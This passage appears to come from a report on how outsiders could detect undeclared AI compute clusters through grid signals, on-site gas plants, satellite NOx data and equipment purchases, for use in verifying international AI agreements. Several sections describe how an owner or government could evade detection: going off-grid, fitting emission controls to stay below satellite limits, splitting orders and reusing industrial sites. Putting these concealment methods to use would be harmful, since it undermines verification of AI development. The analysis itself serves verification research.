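National statistics can reveal only enormous loads. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were exaggerated. Finding a cluster this way would require detecting a much smaller discrepancy. China used about 10,400 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of nearly 1,200 GW. Huawei's site at Horinger, at 170 MW, would be about 0.014% of that. Even if an analyst could reliably notice an unexplained 1%, which is optimistic, a hidden load would have to be about 12 GW to be detected. In Ireland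 1% is only about 40 MW, but few countries that small are likely to build a secret frontier cluster. Provincial figures would make smaller loads detectable in China, though the government publishes those too.

Grid frequency is harder for a government to falsify, because every socket on a connected network carries the same signal. If a large load suddenly disappears, the frequency rises everywhere on the network. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) already relies on sensors across North America that connect at the same low-voltage level as ordinary customers. A foreign government could probably run such a sensor in its embassy.

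A sudden drop in demand raises the frequency more on a small grid than on a large one. In May 2025 data centers around Dublin dropped 387 MW after a cable fault, and *From Grid to Chip* (2026) reports that the frequency rose from about 50.02 to 50.34 Hz. The 3,800 MW loss in Virginia raised the frequency of the much larger eastern American grid to only 60.092 Hz, compared with the normal 60 Hz. If the effect scales proportionally, a 100 MW cluster that tripped would raise the frequency by about 0.08 Hz in Ireland but by only 0.002 Hz in the eastern United States, which is less than the everyday fluctuations there. Readings from one sensor also wouldn't show which customer had tripped, or even whether it was a data center.

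The regular power swings of a training run would be easier to detect than a single trip, because an analyst can average thousands of cycles. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) notes that oscillations at these frequencies spread across an entire connected grid. In January 2019, swings of about 200 MW at a faulty power plant in Florida spread this way. Finding the source is harder, because the method in *Locating Power System Oscillation Sources by Extracting Interharmonics from Synchrophasor Data* (2026) needs measurements from the points where individual plants and large customers join the grid, and a hostile utility would not share them. An outsider might learn that a very large training job was running somewhere in the country, unless the owner had smoothed the load as Meta did.

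## Power plants built on site, behind the meter or off the grid

Utility records are one of the best ways to find an undeclared cluster, but they can miss a data center with its own power plant, which may take little or nothing from the public grid. A new gas-powered site of 100 MW or more still usually leaves more evidence than it avoids, because the plant needs fuel every day and releases exhaust.

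### Why developers build their own plants

Developers build power plants on site mainly for speed. Waiting for a grid connection in the United States can take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a plant for 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion. They think the same gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year, which would pay for the plant in 20 days. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, estimates only $10–12 billion a year, which would still cover the plant's cost in about six months.

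The latest detailed count is from Cleanview, which tracks American data center projects. By October 2026 developers had announced more than 100 gas plants for data centers, with over 115 GW of planned capacity. Of this, 4.9 GW was running and 15.8 GW was under construction, Newsroom America reports. In mid-2026 Thomas, who runs Cleanview, had counted only about 2 GW running, three quarters of it at xAI's sites.

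Other counts of planned capacity are higher, partly because their definitions are broader. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, finds 189 GW in development in the US, including plants that mainly serve data centers but aren't behind the meter. BloombergNEF counts 181 GW worldwide, including 165 GW in the US, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Much of this capacity may never be built. Martos finds 16.9 GW under construction, which is close to Cleanview's figure.

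### A grid link later, or none at all

Behind-the-meter power is generation on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Many of these sites still have a grid connection or expect to get one. In Virginia, Vantage has run a data center entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025, because the local utility could not connect it for years. Vantage plans to connect the site to the grid eventually, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The utility knows about such a site even while supplying it no power. Epoch AI expects almost every data center to connect at some point, so its analysts look for a substation even where a site has its own plant.

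An off-grid site has no grid connection, and its owner may never ask for one, so no utility measures its power use. A frequency sensor elsewhere in the country couldn't detect the site either, because its generators aren't synchronized with the public grid. The largest off-grid site close to opening is OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power.

Some sites fall between these cases, with a grid connection much smaller than their load. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to import only 250 MW from the grid. An estimate based on the import limit would be a quarter of the data center's load.

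An off-grid site needs spare generators, and often batteries to absorb the rapid swings in power demand during AI training. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the power draw of xAI's chips changed by 10–20 MW several times a second, which can wear out turbine shafts, so the company installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries. The energy company Liberty says its data center clients install, on average, half as many megawatts of batteries as of gas generation. This extra equipment can make an off-grid site look more distinctive from above than one that buys its electricity.

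### What 100 MW of gas power leaves behind

Suppose a cluster needs a steady 100 MW, and its gas plant turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A cubic metre of natural gas contains about 38 megajoules, so

fuel power = 100 MW ÷ 0.40 = 250 MW

gas per day = 250 MJ/s × 86,400 s ÷ 38 MJ/m³ ≈ 570,000 m³

All 250 MW ends up as heat, 150 MW of it at the power plant and 100 MW at the data center. A grid-powered cluster of the same size would release only the 100 MW locally.

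A real contract gives almost the same ratio of gas to electricity. The pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to supply 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas, which Holbrook and colleagues say is enough for about 750 MW of engines. That is 566,000 cubic metres a day for each 100 MW. An outsider who learns how much gas a site receives can estimate its electricity use quite well if they know the type of generator.

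Supplying that much gas without a pipeline would be conspicuous. If a large trailer holds 10,000 cubic metres of compressed gas, the site would need 57 deliveries a day, or one every 25 minutes. Some developers use trucks while they wait for a pipeline. Building a pipeline leaves a visible trench and often requires a public filing. One 13-mile line in Louisiana is due to enter service 19 months after its federal filing.

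In the United States, outsiders can sometimes track a site's fuel use more easily than its electricity use, which utilities keep confidential. The operator of the pipeline that serves xAI's plant in Mississippi posts the quantities of fuel scheduled for delivery there each day. Operators of pipelines that stay inside Texas answer to a state regulator rather than a federal one, and may publish less.

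Air permits are the other main document, and they often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out, as Thomas found. The strictest federal review generally begins at 250 US tons a year of any one pollutant. A 100 MW plant with a well-controlled rate of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour would emit about 97 tons if it ran all year, just below the 100-ton threshold for a federal operating permit. It might therefore need only a state or county construction permit, with less public documentation.

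A permit also doesn't show that anyone will build the plant. One Texas developer paid $900 and got authorization for 560 MW of fuel cells in less than a month. The pending air permit at Nexus Hubbard covers 5,230 MW, about seven times what the contracted gas could supply. An analyst who used the permit alone would greatly overestimate the site's likely power use.

The plant itself is fairly easy to recognise in sharp pictures. The Federation of American Scientists study describes gas turbines as neat rows of large units with round exhaust stacks and square grey air filters. Gas engines are harder to identify. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports a permit for 620 engines totalling 2,582 MW, or about 4 MW each. A 100 MW site would need 24 of these plus spares, which from above could easily be mistaken for the diesel backup generators at ordinary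 data centers.

A thermal image could distinguish an on-site power plant from backup generators, which are usually cold. Turbine exhaust is often around 500°C, and a perfect emitter at that temperature gives off about 44 times as much infrared radiation per square metre as one at 27°C. The inside of a stack covers a small area, but it is so hot that it is much easier to notice than a warm chiller. Plants that recover exhaust heat to make steam release much cooler gas.

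### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, commissioned the flights that found 35 turbines at Colossus 1 in spring 2025. A thermal camera showed 33 of them giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. The Federation of American Scientists study treats 15 of the turbines as permitted from 2024, but DeSmog reports that xAI did not apply for those permits until January 2025, months after the site began operating. Without the thermal images, the company could have said that the extra turbines were spares.

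For Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Memphis and the power plant about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. This moved air permitting out of the Tennessee county that had handled Colossus 1. The turbines in Southaven stand on trailers. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that Mississippi's regulator decided they needed no air permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile". As a result, there was no air permit, the best public record of an on-site plant, when the turbines arrived.

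In February 2026, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) reported 27 turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued the company in April, alleging that at least 27 turbines, with at least 495 MW of capacity, were on site on 7 April. By mid-2026, satellite images commissioned by Cleanview showed nearly 60 turbines across the Memphis and Southaven sites, with a combined capacity of about 1.5 GW.

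A state order in July then listed every unit at Southaven. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses the list to put the fleet at 69 turbines and 1,771 MW. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the list's arrival dates that the fleet reached 1.0 GW in April and 1.5 GW in May. The outside counts were therefore reasonable, but one from early April was out of date within weeks.

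Counting turbines is a poor way to estimate how much power a site uses. Qiang and colleagues' emissions figures imply that the Southaven turbines generated about 590 MW on average from April to July, roughly a third to three fifths of their installed capacity. By early summer, an observer who assumed that every turbine was running at full power would have overestimated the site's use by a factor of two or three.

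The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, calling the data center "a matter of paramount national security". The judge refused, and on 30 October 2026 she also ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The case can now proceed, though Arnold & Porter expects appeals (*Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026). The Justice Department's intervention suggests that even an American government might side with an owner who wanted less scrutiny.

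### Nitrogen dioxide measured from orbit

Burning gas at high temperature produces nitrogen oxides (NOx). Satellites can detect one of these, nitrogen dioxide, because it absorbs particular colours of sunlight. NASA's TEMPO instrument measures it over North America every daylight hour, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. TROPOMI, on a European satellite, covers the whole world but passes over less often.

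Gauld and colleagues averaged TEMPO measurements over two-week periods, rotated them so the wind always blew in the same direction, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived. When they tested the method on seven power plants with monitors in their stacks, its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they corrected for this. They first detected a plume from Southaven in December 2025, about four months after the first turbines arrived, and estimated average emissions after February 2026 at 870 kg an hour.

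Qiang and colleagues compared nitrogen dioxide around the turbines at Southaven with levels on the same days and hours in earlier years. The increase from April to July was the most anomalous among 656 American urban locations. It was stronger downwind and grew as turbines arrived. The same method found no increase around a large data center under construction in Louisiana, which suggests that construction machinery did not cause the increase at Southaven.

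They also searched the contiguous United States without specifying a location in advance. For April to July, Southaven ranked first or second in every version of the search, and only a Colorado wildfire ever ranked higher. For August and September, it ranked first among 227,072 grid cells. This is much closer to a successful search without a prior lead than anything Epoch AI has described. But Qiang and colleagues already knew about Southaven, and a new oil refinery might have looked similar.

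The smallest plant this method could detect depends heavily on how clean the turbines are. Qiang and colleagues estimate that they could detect a change of about 100 kg of NOx an hour or more at Southaven, where most of the turbines lack selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most NOx from exhaust. Dividing that limit by the NOx emitted per unit of electricity gives the minimum plant size.

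| Generators | NOx per megawatt-hour | Output that emits 100 kg an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Southaven turbines without SCR | 0.46 kg | About 220 MW |
| Southaven turbines with SCR | 0.04 kg | About 2,500 MW |

A 100 MW plant of either type would be below the detection limit, at least near a city like Memphis. xAI has a permit for 41 permanent turbines with SCR at Southaven. Gauld and colleagues expect these to emit about 47 kg an hour in total, too little for their method to detect. A replacement plant of about 1.2 GW could therefore run there without either group being able to detect its plume.

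Fuel cells would emit even less NOx because they produce electricity from gas without a flame. Developers of Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW site in New Mexico for Oracle, switched to them and now expect about 37 US tons of NOx a year, or 4 kg an hour. But the site still needs a gas pipeline, and its construction is behind schedule.

Estimates of how much NOx the Southaven turbines emit differ by a factor of four. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kg an hour from operating records and the emission rates of each turbine model, while Gauld and colleagues estimated 870 kg. If the higher estimate is right, the turbines without SCR emit about 1.9 kg per megawatt-hour, five times what tests found for two similar turbines elsewhere. That seems high, though turbines can pollute more at partial load. The posted gas deliveries are consistent with the lower estimate, but they show only how much fuel the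 turbines burned, not how much NOx that fuel produced. Until somebody measures emissions at the stacks, nitrogen dioxide is better evidence that a large plant is running than of how many megawatts it produces.

Coarse satellite data seem to work less well at smaller sites. University of Tennessee researchers studied the area around Colossus 1 at TIME's request and found that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by only 3%, although peak levels near the site were 79% higher. A 3% change could easily have another cause, and peaks depend on a few unusual days. Satellites with finer pixels, such as Sentinel-2 and Landsat, can sometimes show a power plant's plume, but Seed Daily reports that they work best over bright, uniform ground.

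### Meta's tents and Amazon's 7.65 GW plant

Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, uses both grid power and off-grid gas turbines. Cleanview reports that Meta opened five conventional buildings there between 2020 and 2023, then began constructing buildings designed for AI, and later added tents on the southern side that are powered by the turbines. An outsider with the utility's records could see how much power the grid-connected buildings use but would miss the tents, and might conclude that the campus had stopped growing.

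Both the tents and the power plant are visible from above. Thomas reports that Meta and another developer, EdgeConneX, are together adding 736 MW of gas generation within a few miles of each other in the same business park. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* that Epoch AI put Prometheus's power use at about 691 MW. But in a business park with several data centers, an image may not show which buildings a plant supplies, so turbine permits matter.

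Documents can reveal a site before it is built. In 2026 Cleanview reported that Amazon was planning a 7.65 GW gas plant in West Texas to power a data center campus, and Amazon confirmed the report within days. Cleanview linked Amazon to the plant in only a few hours, using a database that its staff had spent thousands of hours building. The plant appears to be GW Ranch, which the developer Pacifico Energy had already announced, so the discovery was mainly that Amazon would use it, which satellite images could not have shown.

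At full output and 40% efficiency, the plant would burn about 44 million cubic metres of gas a day, roughly a quarter of Britain's average consumption, so it would need major pipelines. But a planned plant burns no gas, and documents alone can't show whether construction is going ahead. Fermi America said on its website that the first stage of construction was complete at Project Matador, another Texas project, but Cleanview's satellite images showed that none of the data center buildings had started going up.

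Media coverage is a poor guide to which plants are running. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* describes one of the largest on-site plants in the United States, which recently began operating with almost no media attention. Cleanview's success in finding it is encouraging for outside observers there, but the same may not be possible in countries that publish neither permits nor company filings.

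### Solar, coal, water and nuclear power

A cluster that ran on solar power instead of gas would avoid the pipeline and the nitrogen dioxide, but it would need a lot of land. In a sunny desert, panels produce on average about a quarter of their rated power, so a steady 100 MW needs at least 400 MW of panels. At two hectares per megawatt, they would cover 8 square kilometres, or 80,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Sixteen hours of storage would take 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries, about 25 times as much as the developer Crusoe has at its solar-powered data center in Sparks, Nevada, and even that small site keeps the grid as backup.

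| Source of a steady 100 MW | Main signs | Signs that are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | At least 8 km² of panels; hundreds of battery containers | Fuel, exhaust |
| Coal | About 1,000 tonnes of coal a day; stockpile, ash and a tall stack | None of the main ones |
| Hydroelectric | Dam or river intake; power line to the data center | Fuel, exhaust, most of the waste heat from generation |
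| Nuclear | Reactor building and security; about 200 MW of waste heat besides the data center's | Exhaust, daily fuel deliveries |

A solar site is easy to see but not necessarily suspicious, since solar farms are common. An analyst would have to notice that the power goes to a large building nearby instead of to the grid. A new reactor would attract attention for other reasons, and would probably take longer to build than the data center. An existing hydroelectric dam's use for a data center is the hardest to detect, because the dam needs no fuel and its reservoir is already mapped. If its owner diverted 100 MW to a new building, the main new signs would be the building, its coolers and a short power line.

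### Who loses sight of the site

Utilities and grid operators know less about a site that generates its own power. A utility has no consumption data for an off-grid site and may not know the site exists. It can still know a good deal about a site that is waiting for a grid connection or uses the grid as backup, but its meter readings will understate the load.

Going off the grid makes a new gas-powered site of several hundred megawatts in the United States harder to keep secret. Satellite analysts lose very little information and can look for the power plant as well. Gas suppliers, pipeline operators and air-quality regulators also learn about a site that might otherwise have concerned only the electricity company.

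This conclusion is much weaker where the government can keep both the air permit and the gas deliveries secret. Foreign observers would have to rely on images, heat and nitrogen dioxide. The pipeline trench would be visible only until workers covered it and plants grew back, and SCR could reduce even a 1 GW plant's nitrogen dioxide emissions below what satellites can detect. The turbines and stacks would remain visible, but many refineries and chemical works have those too. A spy in the gas company might therefore be more useful than one in the electricity company.

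Using an existing power plant leaves even less evidence. Texas regulators have approved an arrangement for a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County to supply a 760 MW data center. The plant already has its stacks and pipeline, and if it runs as much as before, its fuel use and emissions won't change. Satellites would show a new data center but no change at the plant. The grid operator, however, would notice that up to 760 MW no longer reached the public network.

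If the plant had always supplied a factory instead of the grid, the grid operator would notice nothing either. Heavy industry could therefore be a good place to hide a cluster. The best remaining sign might be at the factory. If a smelter closed and cooled down while its power station kept burning as much fuel as before, a series of thermal images could show this, and an inspector would have good reason to ask where the electricity was going. If the factory cut its output by only a tenth, the images would probably show nothing unusual.

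## Purchases of transformers, turbines, switchgear and cooling plant

An AI data center owner who builds a private power plant still has to buy many of the components that a grid-connected site needs, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*. These purchases leave records, sometimes years before there is a building to photograph. But factories and utilities buy most of the same equipment, and there seems to be no published case of a purchase or tender record revealing an AI site before satellite images did.

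### What a 100 MW site has to buy

Besides transformers, generators and outdoor cooling units, a large site needs switchgear and coolant distribution units. Switchgear consists of cabinets of circuit breakers that divide the supply among the buildings and cut off any part that develops a fault. Coolant distribution units contain the pumps and heat exchangers that move heat from the chips' liquid coolant to the building's water loop.

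Suppose a site has a total facility power of 100 MW, about 80 MW of it for IT. Dividing the load by common unit sizes and adding some spares gives a rough estimate of the equipment needed, though a real design could easily differ by a third. Transformer capacity is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center are nearly the same as megawatts.

| Equipment | Approximate number and size | Main makers | Wait for delivery |
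|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers | 2 of 120 MVA or 3 of 60 MVA, around 100 tonnes each | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, TBEA | 1–4 years |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 100 cabinets | ABB, Schneider Electric, Siemens, Eaton | 44–65 weeks |
| Backup diesel generators | 40 of 3 MW | Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce | 52–80 weeks |
| Gas turbines, if the site makes its own power | 5 or 6 of 30 MW | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Solar Turbines | 18–36 months; over 5 years for some large models |
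| Chillers or cooling towers | 60 air-cooled chillers of 1.75 MW, or 4 or 5 towers of 30 MW with chillers indoors | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin | 40–60 weeks for large indoor chillers |
| Coolant distribution units | 50 of 1.5 MW | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, CoolIT, nVent | No dependable average |

The waits for generators and chillers are the least certain because they come from the Compute Law Blog, which is not a primary source. The blog's range for switchgear starts at 44 weeks, the average that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie gave in *Making the connection* (2025).

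Estimates of how long buyers wait for transformers vary widely. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie average of 128 weeks for large units. ColoradoBiz reports waits of more than 160 weeks in early 2026 for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Analysts at the accounting firm PwC put the longest waits at four years, according to pv magazine (2026). Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives over 12 months for most units and over 24 for the largest. The longer figures mostly describe the United States, so buyers elsewhere may well wait less.

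Gas turbines can have the longest waits. The smaller models that a 100 MW site would need take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*.

### How much of it goes to data centers

Data centers are an important market for makers of this equipment, but usually not the main one. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract, about 20% of them for data centers. In its electrification business, which sells transformers and switchgear, data centers accounted for $2.7 billion of about $6.3 billion in quarterly orders, or 43%. Its transformer subsidiary Prolec GE made 10% of its sales to data centers in 2024 and expected 20% in 2025, according to the investor newsletter Briefs.

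Data centers make up a smaller share of equipment makers' business in India. Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom* reports that data centers account for a fifth of ABB India's outstanding orders. At the generator maker Cummins India, data centers brought in 14% of revenue, up from 2% seven years earlier. Comparable figures for coolant units are scarce, but makers such as Vertiv sell mainly to data centers.

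As these shares grow, an unexplained order becomes more likely to be for a data center, but investigators also have more lawful data centers to rule out. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Wood Mackenzie expects American data centers to spend $65 billion a year on electrical equipment by 2030, up from $20 billion. One secret site's purchases would be a tiny part of that spending.

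### Why the order can come before the building

When equipment takes longer to arrive than a building takes to construct, the buyer has to order it before breaking ground:

head start = delivery time + installation and testing − construction time

Global Data Center Hub estimates that construction takes roughly two years, or 104 weeks. If a transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive and another 20 to install and test, it has to be ordered 128 + 20 − 104 = 44 weeks before construction starts to be ready when construction ends. A large turbine with a five-year wait and 26 weeks of installation has to be ordered about three and a half years before construction starts.

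Equipment orders give earlier warning than satellite images only while shortages keep delivery times long. If a transformer took 52 weeks to arrive, the buyer could order it 32 weeks after construction began, when satellite images would already show the site. A developer in a hurry can also buy used machines or rent them. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, which was too little time to order a new turbine and wait for it to arrive.

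Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before signing a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with their electricity. An observer who learned of the order at the time could have known that someone was planning a very large power plant, but not that Microsoft would be the customer.

### How an outsider might learn of an order

Manufacturers' published totals help in judging the whole industry but are nearly useless for finding one site. GE Vernova's July figure covered about 100 customers in 26 countries, which it did not list. The total had reached 122 GW by October, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats*. The 150–180 MW of turbines for a 100 MW site would be less than 0.2% of that. Jaffe (2026) reports backlogs of 69 GW at Siemens Energy and 35 GW at Mitsubishi.

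Some commercial databases link equipment to projects. Industrial Info Resources says in *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* that it is tracking more than $55 billion in projects that involve GE Vernova. Such databases probably work best for projects whose owners talk about them.

Customs data can be used to identify buyers of imported equipment. Private companies sell American shipping records that list importers and their foreign suppliers, although an importer can ask the government to keep its name confidential. The international customs codes have separate entries for liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA and gas turbines above 5 MW, but not for coolant distribution units, which may be declared as heat exchangers. Tech and Business' *US Electrical Equipment Shortage Threatens AI Data Center Buildout as Imports Stall* reports that American developers buy from the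 Chinese makers TBEA and Sieyuan, so the records can cover a good deal of American construction, though not equipment bought from domestic factories.

Public bodies often have to invite bids openly, and a tender may give a project's purpose, capacity and address. The largest search of Chinese documents that has been described in detail is in *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy organisation SCSP. Strider looked in Chinese-language sources for sites described as "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" and found 207 owned by Chinese organisations, 106 of them operational. It recorded the address, the computing capacity and the companies involved where it could.

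Strider included only sites that had been publicly announced before March 2025, so its method could not test whether documents would reveal a secret site. It may also have missed some public sites. An analyst at a research center affiliated with a Chinese ministry had counted more than 250 AI computing centers built or under construction by mid-2024, though the definitions may differ.

Air permits that name turbine models can link an order to a place. Transport records can too, because a 100-tonne transformer needs a special trailer or rail wagon and usually a permit for its route. But by the time the transformer travels, construction is often well under way. The manufacturer's engineers learn the destination earlier, since they help plan the installation. They might tell an investigator where a transformer went without knowing what it would power.

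Cleanview's report on Amazon's planned gas plant in West Texas comes closest to a discovery from documents, but it drew on project records rather than supplier orders. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of open-source intelligence, a specialist in satellite imagery says that analysts can also track large data centers through announcements of chip purchases, though an owner who wanted secrecy would not announce them.

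### Which purchases point to AI

How much a purchase reveals depends on who else makes it. For any item,

odds after = odds before × (share of AI clusters that buy it ÷ share of other sites that buy it)

Suppose investigators have 100 unexplained sites of 100 MW each, and one is an AI cluster. All of them need high-voltage transformers, so learning that a site bought some leaves the probability that it is the AI cluster at 1%. If nine in ten AI clusters and one in ten other sites buy dozens of chillers, a chiller order raises that probability to about 8%. If nine in ten AI clusters but only one in 200 other sites buy dozens of coolant distribution units, an order for those alone raises it to about 65%.

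These shares are assumptions because nobody seems to have measured them, but only large errors in them would change the top or bottom of the ranking.

| Rank | Purchase | Other likely buyers | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dozens of coolant distribution units | Supercomputer centers, liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mines | Densely packed computers, probably for AI |
| 2 | Power distribution for racks of 100 kW or more | Supercomputer centers | Much the same |
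| 3 | Dozens of diesel generators with large battery systems | Ordinary data centers, chip factories | A data center of some kind |
| 4 | Dozens of chillers or several large cooling towers | Factories, airports, district cooling companies | A great deal of low-temperature heat |
| 5 | Medium-voltage switchgear | Almost any large site | A large electrical load |
| 6 | High-voltage transformers or gas turbines | Utilities and heavy industry | A large electrical load or a power plant |

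Even the first two don't show whether the chips are training models.

Purchases of new kinds of equipment may be especially revealing while few buyers use them. GE Vernova has built a 5 MW solid-state transformer, which changes voltage with power electronics, and planned to deliver it in 2026 to its first hyperscaler customer (one of the largest cloud companies). An order for 20 of these would currently be a strong sign of a data center. That sign would weaken if, for example, charging stations for electric trucks adopted the technology.

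Building size also affects how suspicious an order for cooling towers is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. They estimate that 10,000 H100e fit into about 2,000 square metres, so an order for large towers for a building that size would be much more suspicious than the same order for a big factory.

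The equipment that points most clearly to an AI cluster is also the easiest to obtain quietly. A coolant distribution unit is roughly the size of a server rack and fits in an ordinary truck, and a competent engineering company could assemble one from standard pumps and heat exchangers. A large transformer is hard to make and hard to move unnoticed, but it has so many possible buyers that a purchase is weak evidence of an AI cluster.

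### How a purchase can escape notice

China has little need to buy this equipment abroad. Chen Li's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction* describes Chinese manufacturers as strong enough that they are expanding their foreign sales. Orders inside China would leave no import records, and the government could tell a state-owned manufacturer to say nothing about them. Foreign observers would then depend on spies or on tenders that China chose to publish.

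Elsewhere, the buyer named on an order may not be the one who will use the equipment. In the Microsoft example, the buyer was an oil company. A utility may own the substation, and a construction company may buy the chillers. An owner could also split an order for 60 chillers among four companies, so that each buys 15, as a large factory might.

Some orders have no destination. In July, 63 GW of GE Vernova's 116 GW were reservations for factory slots that customers had not yet turned into firm orders. Megaproject reports that transformer buyers are also using framework agreements and capacity reservations. These need not name a site. Buyers can also stockpile finished equipment, as American utilities did with pole-top transformers in 2022 and 2023, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. Those units are far too small for a data center, but a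 government could store bigger ones the same way.

Reusing an industrial site avoids the largest purchases. A closed aluminium smelter already has transformers and switchgear, which is one reason why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter. The new owner would still have to buy cooling equipment for the chips, which is the most revealing purchase. But *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that equipment for a cluster in an ordinary industrial building can arrive in ordinary shipments.

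No general rule requires anyone to report these purchases. In the United States, AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Oversight and Transparency Mechanisms* finds no comprehensive system for tracking even the electricity and other resources that data centers use. ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* proposes standard federal reporting that would include backup generators and cooling. Such reporting would improve the data on known sites, but an owner hiding a cluster would not report it.

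### Monitoring purchases as banks monitor payments

Requiring sellers to report sales might work better, because they have no secret cluster to protect. Banks already have a similar duty to check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions to a government unit, which looks for connections among the reports. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000.

The same approach applied to AI would require sellers of turbines, transformers and liquid cooling to record the real buyer and the destination. They would report any order above a set size and any unusual order, such as one from a warehouse company for 20 MW of liquid cooling. A central office would compare these reports with permits, company registers, import records, job advertisements, electricity use and satellite images. A shell company's order for chillers would be weak evidence of a large AI cluster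 by itself, but stronger if the delivery address also had a new 100 MW grid connection and no announced tenant.

The idea of finding AI clusters through equipment purchases is still rough, and nobody seems to have tested it. Published verification schemes concentrate on chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six track chip production and only two, including Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use financial intelligence. None of the comparison's categories covers transformers or cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues count open-source information among the less robust supplements to their main methods.

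It makes sense to start with chips, because every AI cluster needs them and very few companies make them. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels. Equipment reports would be most useful for finding chips bought before tracking began, since those chips still need power and cooling wherever they go.

The work of checking reports would vary greatly between items. Buyers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA, and a small office could look into every one. GE Vernova alone planned to ship about 10,500 units of one type of switchgear in 2026, so useful reports on switchgear would be hard to find among the rest. American financial companies already cause the same problem in banking by filing millions of suspicious activity reports a year, partly because they risk a penalty for missing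 a crime and usually face none for reporting an innocent customer.

Another objection is that a record of orders would reveal where companies plan to expand and how fast. AI Now Institute reports that developers already resist disclosure, arguing that it would tip off competitors or threaten national security. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification in general could centralise information and power. Limiting who can search the records would help with both concerns but would slow checks somewhat.

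The most serious objection to purchase monitoring is that a government hiding its own cluster would exempt it from the rules. Nuclear supplier controls have the same weakness against a state that can make its own equipment. Purchase monitoring would therefore work best against private companies and against countries that import their equipment. It would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other unless each could inspect the other's manufacturers.

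A rule that covered only liquid cooling above, say, 10 MW for one destination would avoid some of these drawbacks, because sellers would file far fewer reports and nearly all would concern data centers. An owner could get around the rule by using older air-cooled chips such as the H100, but would then need a larger building and more electricity for the same computing capacity, which would make the cluster easier to find by other methods.

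## How small a cluster can be and still be found

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. This figure comes from one small test and assumes that the owner isn't hiding anything. The limit matters most for a government deciding what an AI agreement could enforce, because clusters below it could already break some of the proposed rules.

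The minimum detectable size is the smallest cluster that a stated method finds with a stated probability. This figure is useful only with a false-positive rate, because a method that flagged every building in a country would find every cluster.

### From 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared four cluster sizes by the cooling each would need and how many ordinary buildings have the same equipment. Their power figures assume H100s at about 1 kW each.

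A cluster of 10,000 H100e would usually have large water-cooled chillers or tall cooling towers on the ground, which make economic sense only above 5–10 MW. Such a cluster needs 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have so much cooling.

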